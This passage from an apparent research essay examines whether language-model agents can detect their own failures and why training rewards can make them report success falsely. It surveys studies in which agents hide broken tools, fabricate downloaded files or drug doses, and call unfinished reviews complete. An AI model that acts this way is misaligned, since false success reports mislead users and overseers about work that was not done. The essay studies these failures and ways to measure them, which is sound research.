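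Singh and colleagues also tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. When "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, Llama was close to chance and Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. Both models may simply have been responding to something unusual.

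Singh and colleagues concede that a model could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, so failing this test doesn't rule out introspection. Some evidence also suggests that models respond to more than strange text. Lindsey found that models could name a concept injected while they were reading a sentence and still copy out the sentence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three smaller models could identify which of ten tokens had received an injection. All three beat the 10% expected from guessing, and their accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept words into the text instead of injecting them.

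The same task helps with the worry about agreeableness, because it has no "yes" answer to favor. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) addresses that worry with control questions such as "Is the Earth flat?", which a model should answer with "no" even under injection. Lindsey found that injection did not increase "yes" answers to such questions in Opus 4.1, but Macar and colleagues describe earlier work on Mistral-22B in which injection shifted answers to control questions about as much as answers to the real question.

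*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models do not report injected pain states. This may be partly because its prompts asked for answers in a fixed format, with a category, an intensity and a confidence. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in Qwen3-235B.

Singh and colleagues' most relevant result for the invoice agent comes from a different kind of experiment. Li Ji-An and colleagues had computed labels from a model's activations, much as a failure probe computes a score. They showed the model sentences with these labels and asked it to label new ones, which it did better than chance. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers on the word representations that enter the model's first layer, before the model has computed anything from them. For one type of label, these classifiers did as well as the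 model or better. Another type was based on whether a sentence described unethical behavior. For this type, Singh and colleagues built a new label from randomly shuffled data, which removed any connection to ethics. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

A model can predict a label computed from its own activations using the text alone. If the invoice agent's stated confidence matched the probe's score, the agent might have used the failure signal, or it might have relied on features of the text that also affect the probe's score, such as a long log with few tests.

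A crude warning signal would be enough for the user, provided it appeared more often in failed repairs than in successful ones. Introspection in the stronger sense, where the agent represents its own representations, matters less here.

### Letting the model act instead

A model trained to deny having internal states might not report them accurately. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore studies models' behavior rather than their self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or hand it over. If it has access to its own uncertainty, it should hand over the questions it was uncertain about when it answered them earlier. Its token probabilities on those earlier answers, or whether they were correct, serve as the measure of uncertainty.

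A model could also do well by handing over any question that looks hard, so Ackerman controlled for surface features of the questions. For most of the models tested, choices still followed the earlier uncertainty to some extent. A second game tested whether models could assess the answer they were about to give and change it when that helped. The models ranked rather differently in this game, which suggests that access to one kind of state doesn't guarantee access to another. Ackerman describes both abilities as limited and dependent on context.

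An equivalent test for the invoice agent would let it choose between submitting its repair and sending it to a reviewer, with a penalty for unnecessary reviews and a larger one for submitting bad repairs. If it sent failed attempts at a task for review more often than successful attempts at the same task, it would be using information about the particular attempt, regardless of what it reported in its final messages, although that information could come from the log.

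### Representations a model can and cannot report

Suppose that a model does have a failure signal. Whether the signal can reach the report may depend on the form in which the model encodes it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model can put into words, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, starts by measuring how small changes to the activations at layer ℓ and token t affect the final activations at the same token or a later one, t′:

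J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over token positions and 1,000 texts. It removes effects that depend on one particular context and keeps the model's general tendency to express something. The lens then turns any activations h_ℓ into a ranking of words:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations make the model likely to say at some point, if the occasion arises. Each token has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as the part of the activations that a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, can reproduce.

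They then tested whether the J-space affects what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When it was about to say "soccer", they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, and it said "rugby". They next split ordinary representations of such concepts into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of a representation's variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

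This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. It is more surprising that some tasks use information without drawing on its J-space form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space:

| Task | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
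| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The model continued in Spanish, so it still had the information, but its report matched the altered version. The last row also fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an irregularity without using the information needed to describe it.

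In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers appeared there and the model answered correctly. The model could use information that was not in a reportable form, and a question could bring that information into reportable form.

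If failure signals work like this, the invoice agent might use its failure signal to decide which file to open next but leave it out of the summary because the instruction to summarize never brought the signal into the J-space. A direct question, such as "Which invoices could still be wrong?", might then produce a better answer than the summary did. Researchers could test this by splitting the failure probe's direction into parts inside and outside the J-space and steering along each. A probe can do well on information that lies mostly outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues split probes for unspoken steps in a model's reasoning, the J-space part typically made up only 10 to 15% of the probe, although it accounted for most of the effect on the answer.

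The lens picks up some problems in code. In one example, it showed Sonnet 4.5 detecting a bug in code the model had been asked to read. But the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token, such as "bug", so it doesn't cover a more specific one like "invoices that span two months are still wrong".

### From a planted disturbance to a failure signal

Detecting an injected concept differs from reading one's own failure signal and is probably easier in some respects. Researchers choose an injection strength that works, and the injected concept has no connection to the conversation. A failure signal arises from the model's normal processing of the task, and it may not be unusual, because agents often fail. A mechanism that detects unusual states might therefore miss a typical failure.

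A user reading a report on invoices also needs to know what is wrong, not only that something unusual is happening, and the open models did worst at naming the injected concept. Training can improve this. According to Macar and colleagues, Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models that detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts they had not seen in training, without false alarms. This training was possible because the researchers knew what they had injected on every trial. For a failure signal, researchers know only whether the repair failed, and a model can learn to predict that from the log instead of from its internal state.

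The experiments show that language models can, at least sometimes, report on their internal states. Together with the work on stated confidence, they show that activations can influence what a model says about itself by an internal route. They don't show that such a route exists for failures in long tasks.

### Comparing a model's report with an outsider's

To test directly whether a model can access its own states, researchers could compare its report on its own run with another model's report on the same transcript. For example, model A might have almost edited a third function at step 12 of a code repair. The transcript records only the edit A made, but A's activations could also reflect how close the choice was. Model B, given only the transcript, would have to guess.

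The experiment could run as follows:

1. A and B each attempt the same set of tasks several times, and hidden tests determine which repairs failed.
2. The researchers stop each run just before the final message. They ask both models for the probability that a hidden test will fail, and give B everything that A had in front of it, including any written reasoning.
3. They calculate the AUROC within each task, so that neither model gains from knowing which tasks are hard.
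4. They do the same with B's runs, in case one model is simply the better judge of code.

The last step gives a measure of each model's advantage on its own work:

self-advantage = ½ × [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

"A on B" means A's AUROC when it judges B's runs. Suppose A scores 0.70 on its own runs and B scores 0.65 on them. A's lead could come from privileged access or from being a better reviewer. If A also beats B on B's runs, by 0.68 to 0.63, the self-advantage is zero, and A is just the better reviewer. If B instead scored 0.73 on its own runs and A still scored 0.68 on them, the self-advantage would be 0.05.

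Researchers should also vary whether the prompt describes a run as the model's own or as someone else's. The model would have nearly the same information either way. If it became more confident when told the run was its own, that would be evidence of bias rather than access to its own states.

A positive self-advantage would not show that A used the signal the probe detects. Researchers could test this by weakening that signal just before A answers and checking whether its advantage shrinks. If A had no advantage, but a probe on its activations separated failed from successful attempts better than either model's report, then A's activations would contain a failure signal that its report did not usefully reflect. A might lack access to the signal, or training might have taught it not to report the signal. A might also be misreporting deliberately, if it had a reason to hide its failures.

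Research on simpler tasks has produced mixed results. Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, and they predicted it better than other models trained on records of that behavior. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but point out that a model might predict its behavior by simulating its response, without monitoring any state. Song and colleagues found that some smaller models couldn't introspect on their knowledge of language.

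The choice of B also affects the result. A much weaker B would make A look introspective just because B can't follow the code, although judging B's runs as well should reveal this. A close relative of A might have many of the same internal states when it reads the transcript, which could hide a real advantage for A. Using several outside models of similar ability from different developers would be better, with some trained on A's past runs so that they also learn which kinds of mistake A tends to make.

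## Comparisons across training: does training suppress doubt?

A trained agent that reports success despite an internal failure signal may have lost a habit of expressing doubt, or may never have had one. Training suppressed doubt only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training. They also need a reason to expect training to suppress doubt, and the way developers reward success reports gives them one.

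### How a reward can favor false reports

Suppose that 30% of the invoice agent's repairs succeed. During training, a grader gives 1 point for a success report that it accepts and nothing for one that it rejects. It accepts every true report, but its tests are incomplete, so it also accepts half of the false ones. Admitting failure earns 0.2. The average reward for claiming success is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

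which is more than three times the reward for admitting failure.

The failure signal doesn't help the agent earn more reward in this situation. If a repair has a chance q of working, reporting success earns q + (1 − q) × 0.5, or 0.5 + 0.5q. Even when the repair is certain to have failed, reporting success earns 0.5. The agent therefore does best by claiming success whatever the signal indicates. But the signal may still help it decide whether to run another test, so this reward creates no incentive to erase the signal.

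A perfect grader would not fully solve the problem. The expected reward for reporting success would then be q, the chance that the repair works, so admitting failure would earn more only when q is below 20%. An agent that thought its repair had a 30% chance of working would still expect more reward for claiming success.

Many developers train models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four of eight final messages claim success and score 0.65 on average, and the other four admit failure and average 0.2, the group's average is 0.425. The claims of success score 0.225 above it and the admissions of failure 0.225 below, so the next version of the agent admits failure less often. This process doesn't require the agent to represent what the grader or a future user will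 believe.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested an incentive of this kind on logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model received a reward of 0.6 for saying that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It received a reward of r for saying that the goal doesn't follow, but only if it also correctly listed everything that does. A model with three billion parameters produced a correct list in 77% of its attempts, so the honest answer to an unprovable puzzle had a higher average reward only if 0.77r was greater than 0.6.

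Before this training, the model answered 99% of the unprovable puzzles honestly. With r at 0.466, the honest answer was worth only 0.36 on average, and the share of honest answers fell to 59% after 20 training steps and to zero after 40. With r at 0.97, the honest answer was worth 0.75, and two runs ended with 96% and 98% of answers honest.

Rewards for true claims can also encourage false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov trained another model to judge whether programs were correct, with rewards that slightly favored finding bugs. It recognized 66% of buggy programs before this training, but only 26% after ten steps. When they trained it only on buggy programs instead, it recognized 92% after ten steps, though it soon called every program buggy. Learning to say "correct" about correct programs had apparently made the model say it about buggy ones too. They ran each version only once, but the invoice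 agent could learn the same way. Each reward for truthfully reporting "Everything works" might make the agent more likely to send that message after a failed repair.

### Overconfidence after post-training

Researchers had noticed the effects of post-training on confidence before these experiments. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were less well calibrated after post-training. In 2024, Leng and colleagues found that *reward models*, which score responses during training in place of human raters, tended to score confident answers higher regardless of their quality. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that evaluations encourage guessing when they give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If they instead deduct λ points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being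 right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of one point.

*Instruction tuning*, often the first stage of post-training, trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models in a set of 30 from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, they compared the confidence each model stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, with what they call its internal confidence, the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

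| | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between stated and internal confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| Calibration error of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |
| Correlation between stated and internal confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |

The instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than the base models, and their stated confidence was further from both their internal confidence and their accuracy. But stated and internal confidence were, if anything, more closely correlated than in the base models (p = 0.054). If instruction tuning had mainly weakened the relationship between the two, the correlation should have fallen, so the results look more like an upward shift in stated confidence.

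But these results don't show what happened to a failure signal. Zhang and colleagues didn't use a probe, and training also changes the answer probabilities, which were often close to 1 in the larger instruction-tuned models. The prompts for base models included two worked examples with confidence scores, while those for instruction-tuned models included instructions about the format. The researchers found that the choice of example scores affects the confidence models state. They describe their analysis as diagnostic rather than causal.

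Studies of output probabilities have found changes in both directions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors across stages of post-training, and in one family of models the count rose to 621, nearly ten times the base model's. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a Qwen model's token probabilities clearly separated right from wrong solutions once it had committed to a line of reasoning. Training can therefore make a model sound more certain while its output still contains useful information about its mistakes.

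### Measuring the signal and the report together

To show that training suppresses doubt, researchers need to measure both the failure signal and the report before and after training. Suppose an early version of the invoice agent warns users after 60% of its failed repairs and the final version does so after 10%. If a probe separates failed from successful attempts at the same task equally well in both versions, training has suppressed doubt that the agent used to express. If the early version also warned users after only 10% of failures, training didn't suppress the warnings, because they were just as rare before. If the probe's AUROC fell to 0.5 in the final version, training may have removed the signal.

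Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version is hard because the base model may not give a usable report. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, planned to make this comparison for Qwen2.5-7B. When they asked the base model to choose among five confidence labels, it chose "certain" or "no idea" almost every time. The rules they had set in advance required at least three different labels, so they had to abandon the comparison.

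For trained models too, how much doubt researchers find depends on how they ask. Across the five models Ghosh and colleagues studied, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical confidence ratings were 90% or higher. Yet when the models could pass on a question and would lose two points for a wrong answer, they passed on 27% of the questions they had rated this highly. A model that never states doubt may still show it in its choices, so testing with only one format could make training seem to suppress doubt more completely than it does.

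*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) comes close to the required comparison for questions that a model can't answer. Fine-tuning on a question-answering dataset made a model much less willing to admit ignorance. Probes trained on the original model still worked well on the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model's honesty recovered substantially after only 60 further updates. This is a good example of suppression, but the signal concerns the question rather than a particular attempt to answer it.

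Bottman and Oblomkov's puzzles are a more controlled test. They made each unprovable puzzle by changing one element of one rule in a provable puzzle, so both versions had the same facts, length and number of rules. They trained a probe on the model before reinforcement learning to separate the two kinds, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had stopped giving honest answers. The probe still ranked provable puzzles above unprovable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that these models still represent the truth, although they no longer report it.

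But the probe's scores had also shifted, which AUROC doesn't measure. With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55 to 98% of unprovable puzzles as provable, in line with the models' false answers. This shift is hard to interpret, partly because the original model was almost always honest, so a probe trained on it can't easily distinguish a representation that the goal has no proof from a plan to answer that it has none. If the probe's scores partly reflected the planned answer, they would shift when the answer changed. The experiment therefore shows that the models still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, but not that they still judged the unprovable ones to be unprovable.

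Two other comparisons provide less direct evidence that internal information survives post-training, and neither concerns a model's own failures. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction representing truth is very similar before and after post-training. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) tested three models on sequences from an unfamiliar random process. Probes could recover what the models had inferred about the process's hidden state nearly as well after post-training as before.

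*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks whether OLMo-2-7B could recall information from its prompt. Fine-tuning on example responses reduced recall failures from 194 to 58 out of 400, while a probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. The model's own ranking of the possible answers also moved closer to the probe's, so in this case training strengthened both the signal and its expression. In a related model, recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, with no clear trend in the probe. But the researchers retrained the probe at each stage, so it may have found the information in a new form that the model's output no longer used.

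### A higher bar for bad news

Training could suppress bad news by cutting the link between a signal and a report, or by leaving the link in place and making the model need stronger evidence before it admits a problem. An experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, helps distinguish these. They studied shopping assistants before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains models towards responses that people rate highly. This version rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In each conversation the user wanted a particular feature, such as 5G, and the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had it, lacked it or might have it. For Llama-3-8B, they report how often the assistant told the user that the feature was there:

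| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues argue that the model hadn't become confused about the truth but "uncommitted to reporting it". They estimated its beliefs by asking multiple-choice questions and recording the probability of each answer, and found that its claims had moved away from these estimates. To measure the separation, they propose a *Bullshit Index*:

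BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's estimated belief that a statement is true and whether the model claims the statement is true. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, so researchers need the sign of r to tell sincerity from systematic lying.

The rates in the table suggest that the assistant was less indifferent to the truth than the term "bullshit" implies. After RLHF, it still claimed the feature much more often when the product had it than when it didn't. The percentages understate this difference because they are close to their upper limit. Log-odds, the scale on which the probe in Section 1 adds up its evidence, give a fairer comparison. The difference in log-odds between products with and without the feature fell by about a quarter, from 3.96 to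 3.05, while the log-odds of claiming an absent feature rose by 2.76. On this scale, RLHF mostly moved every answer towards "yes" and weakened the influence of the evidence only somewhat.

This is similar to the outweighed signal in Section 4. Bottman and Oblomkov likewise found that, at the start of training, an update on one puzzle moved the model's answers to all the puzzles almost equally. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a related change inside Llama-3.1-8B. Post-training left the parts that retrieve an answer almost unchanged but strengthened those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt, so the opinion had more weight relative to the model's own answer.

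In the shopping experiment, the assistant could read the relevant fact in its prompt. The invoice agent's failure signal is probably much weaker evidence than that fact, so a strong habit of reporting success could hide it almost completely. None of these studies measured both a coding agent's failure signal during a task and its final reports, before and after training.

### Does learning to make false claims spread?

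An agent that learns to report success falsely might learn only that habit, or it might become willing to mislead people in general. In a July 2026 experiment, two researchers tested whether training on false statements has the wider effect. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the writer's gender for each of 400 blog posts, give its reasoning and commit to an answer. The model was wrong 29% of the time.

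They then trained copies of the model on its own responses. In one comparison, they took the 284 responses with correct answers and made a second set with the same reasoning but the opposite answers. If training on false answers alone made a model dishonest, the copy trained on the second set should have become less honest on unrelated subjects.

On 90 questions about topics that the Chinese government censors, the two sets produced the same scores for evasion and for repeating the government's account. Training on either set made the model repeat that account about 14 percentage points less often than before, so the training had an effect, but the false answers did not add to it. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern.

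A model that learns a wrong answer may simply have learned a mistaken rule, so the researchers looked for answers that contradicted information inside the model. They sampled 16 responses to each blog post and kept 34 that were false but persuasive. A probe that read the activations before the model began to reason identified the blogger's true gender in 74% of these cases.

Training on the 34 answers had a slightly stronger effect. Of the four training sets compared at this stage, it produced the most dishonest model on the censorship questions and was the only one that made the model repeat the government's account more often. But it did not change the model's honesty under pressure on the MASK test, and the researchers did not run all their other tests on this model. Telling the model that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect.

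These results count against the idea that any gap between a model's activations and its statements will grow into general dishonesty. They are weaker evidence about statements a model knows to be false, because 34 examples may be too few to change a model much. With so few cases, the 74% is also compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 85%. And a probe trained on the authors' actual genders could recover a gender that the model had never inferred, or had inferred and then abandoned while reasoning.

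Fine-tuning on narrow data can sometimes make a model less honest outside the training task. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on insecure code. It then scored 36.8 for honesty on the part of MASK that asks for disinformation, compared with 71.2 after training on normal code. Training on incorrect medical advice reduced the honesty score on another part of the test from 55.1 to 38.0. Mixing 1% bad medical examples into ordinary training data reduced honesty by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 8% in Llama, relative to the original models.

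The effect was uneven. Training on incorrect mathematics lowered honesty on one part of MASK but not on the disinformation part. On a separate test of deception, Llama trained on severely insecure code scored 26.8%, almost the same as the original model's 26.9%. With 5% bad medical examples mixed into its training data, its deception rate was 21.1%, lower than the 25.7% with none.

The two sets of experiments also used different tasks and controls. Insecure code and bad medical advice can harm the person who asked for help, and a model may connect them with other kinds of wrongdoing, whereas guessing a blogger's gender wrong has no such connection. The July experiment had a cleaner control because it reversed the answers and left the reasoning unchanged, while Hu and colleagues' good and bad examples differed in many ways besides truth.

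A false success report gives the user unwarranted reassurance, as the bad medical advice does. The model also produced the report itself, often without any obvious sign that it was false, as with the blog answers. It is therefore still an open question whether rewarding such reports makes a model more willing to deceive in general. If it does, a habit that began as trained suppression could later lead to deliberate misreporting.

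### Whose dishonesty would it be?

If training has only raised the threshold for admitting failure, the invoice agent's words no longer have their ordinary meaning. "Everything works" might indicate a 40% chance of success, and a message with a small reservation might indicate 10%. A user who knew this could adjust for it, as people do with a colleague who is always optimistic. But most users will take the message literally, and the agent may not represent the difference between what its message indicates and what they will understand.

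That makes the report misleading, but probably not a lie. The case for dishonesty is stronger if the agent still acts on its doubt and would admit it when asked neutrally (Section 2). The July experiment's researchers observe that current models often oversell their work, appear embarrassed when someone points this out, and then do it again. A person caught in a lie would be more likely to defend it. The researchers' observation is a general impression, not a measurement, but it fits a local habit better than a settled aim to deceive.

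Some writers hold developers responsible. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu define a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent, because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. Liang and colleagues instead look at the model's effective intent (the outcomes it favors) and effective belief (how it represents reality). Both views could be right, since a model could have belief-like states that its reports contradict while its developers remain responsible for rewarding the contradiction.

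The developers' knowledge matters here, as the company's did in the false brochure example in Section 2. By 2026, developers have good reason to expect that unchecked success reports will sometimes receive higher rewards than honest admissions. A developer makes a reckless assertion of its own if it uses such rewards, doesn't measure how often the agent falsely reports success, and still tells customers that the agent's reports are reliable.

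## Behavioural tests of agents that report success falsely

If the invoice agent is deliberately hiding its failures, it should write "Everything works" after a failed repair more often when success earns a bonus, and less often when the user is about to run a full set of tests. A trained habit of sounding confident should persist in both cases (Section 2). Researchers can test for this difference without access to the model's activations, which developers of commercial agents rarely share.

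If the agent lacks access and the log doesn't show the failure, a bonus may still make the agent sound more confident, but it should do so equally after failed and successful attempts at a task. If claims of success rise from 60% to 80% after both kinds of attempt, the agent has only become more optimistic. If they rise from 30% to 80% after failed attempts but stay at 95% after successful ones, the agent could tell failure from success, and the bonus changed what it reported.

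### When the failure is in plain view

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 simple tasks that they couldn't complete as asked, usually because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their superiors. If g is the user's goal, τ the record of what the agent did and R the final report, an agent commits *upward deception* when

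Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report describes a success and the record shows a failure. A second language model, GPT-5, judged the reports. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models on 40 tasks of each type:

| Obstacle | What counted as misreporting | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | GPT-4.1 27.5%, Kimi-k2 97.5% |
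| The file lacks the information needed | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | Llama-3.1-405B 55%, Kimi-k2 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | Llama-3.1-405B 2.5%, GLM-4.5 90% |
| There is no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | Gemini-2.5-Pro 30%, Llama-3.1-405B and one DeepSeek model 97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | GPT-5 0%, one DeepSeek model 82.5% |

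In the last type of task, the agents wrote the missing document themselves and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases on average. This figure excludes invented files that the agent labeled as synthetic, as GPT-5 consistently did.

The definition doesn't mention belief or intent, so it also covers honest errors, such as when an agent misreads an irrelevant file and answers from it. But some of the logs show that the agent had registered the problem. In one, the agent's search for a drug dose returned "Dose found: None", and the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This was at least a reckless assertion in the sense of Section 2.

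Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for the DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. For the 2026 conference version, they also gave an agent a tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

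These changes made it easier for the agent to admit failure but did not reduce any benefit of hiding it. An agent determined to deceive could have ignored the new tool. The large drop for broken reading tools therefore suggests that many agents had prioritized giving the required answer and had no obvious place to mention the problem. The tool might also have signaled that admitting failure was acceptable, which would matter to an agent that was hiding failures to please the user. Guo and colleagues favor an explanation without intent, in which training rewards answers that look complete and agents treat error messages as minor glitches.

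Zhu and colleagues removed the agent's own choices from the test. In each of their 100 tasks, the model receives a request and the record of a tool call that has already failed, and it only has to write the reply. *False success* is a claim that the unavailable action or task succeeded, and *fabricated detail* is specific content that would have required the missing evidence. Six models answered each task twice under three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 replies:

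| Instructions | False success | Fabricated detail | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limitations and make no unsupported claims | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The plain request for transparency helped some models much more than others. It reduced false success from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four fields, no model exceeded 2%. But all 100 tasks involved a failure, so the experiment can't show whether the fields would also lead agents to deny real successes.

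The false claims came mostly from prompts that forced a choice between fixed answers and from the "conceal failure" prompts. In the first three models tested, the rate under the basic instructions was 85% for forced choices and close to zero for prompts that were neutral, stressed urgency or mentioned an expected answer. The overall rate of 28.5% for these models implies a rate of roughly 50 to 60% for "conceal failure". Each condition used different tasks, so Zhu and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the wording. But the pattern gives little support to the idea that pressure alone makes models lie, and it agrees with Guo and colleagues' result on answer formats.

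In both benchmarks, the failure appears in text the model has just processed, so lack of access to an internal state can't explain why the report leaves it out. Having the information isn't enough to produce an honest report, so an agent with full access to an internal failure signal might leave that out too. But learning to pass on error messages wouldn't necessarily help the invoice agent, because its log contains none. Such an improvement can also be narrow. GPT-5 reported every failed download when the document didn't exist, but left 72.5% of failed downloads unreported when the tool was missing.

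### How often agents report failures as successes

When nobody sabotages the tools, an agent often has to work out for itself that it has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that agents reported 45 to 76% of such failures as successes, but this range combines two measurements and leaves out a third.

The lower end comes from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. Advani classified the closing messages of 1,730 failed runs by their wording, and human labels matched these classifications in 91.5% of a sample of 200. Agents claimed success in 36% of the failed runs overall. The rate was 45 to 48% in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

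The upper end, 75.8%, comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and music and then record "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Advani excluded runs in which the agent recorded nothing, and two agent designs that recorded success whenever they finished. The figure therefore covers 1,879 failures by agents that sometimes recorded "fail".

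The simulated user in telecom can check the result, so the 3% there may reflect the agent's sensitivity to being found out. It may also reflect better information, since the user can tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work. Telecom was also the only domain where the user could check, and its tasks differed from the others, so Advani treats the link between checking and fewer false reports as a hypothesis.

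In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an agent that controlled a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks. It claimed success in 64 of these failures and declared failure in none, although it had a command for doing so. Its written reasoning was often less confident than its report. In one failed run, it wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then marked the task as done. Phrases such as "not working" and "going in circles" appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, though failed runs were also 2.4 times as long. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, and an agent that meant to hide its doubts would have had little reason to write them down where its developers could read them.

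Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested claims they could check against the agent's own actions. They asked 12 models to review sets of files and describe the scope of their review. They applied no pressure and broke no tools. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so about 80% were misleading. The misleading share was 59% for Claude Opus 5 and 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

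Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This pattern fits a habit of calling reviews complete better than it fits a decision about what to hide, although an agent that never expected a check could also claim completeness every time.

Developers now look for this behavior in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety reports published with a model) for its Claude 5 models. It also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. These entries confirm that the problem occurs outside academic benchmarks, but they don't show why a model makes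 a false claim. The problem persists in newer models. In an example from *sudo L7* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 opened a report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" although known labeling problems remained.

### A simpler question as a test of belief

False reports alone don't show what the agent believed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer belief from a second, easier question. Each prompt lists, in random order, who can contact whom (Ann can contact Bob, Bob can contact Cara, and so on). The model must say whether the first person can reach the last. In half of the problems one link is missing, so the answer is no. After a problem with a missing link, the researchers ask the model about a shorter part of the chain that includes the same missing link.

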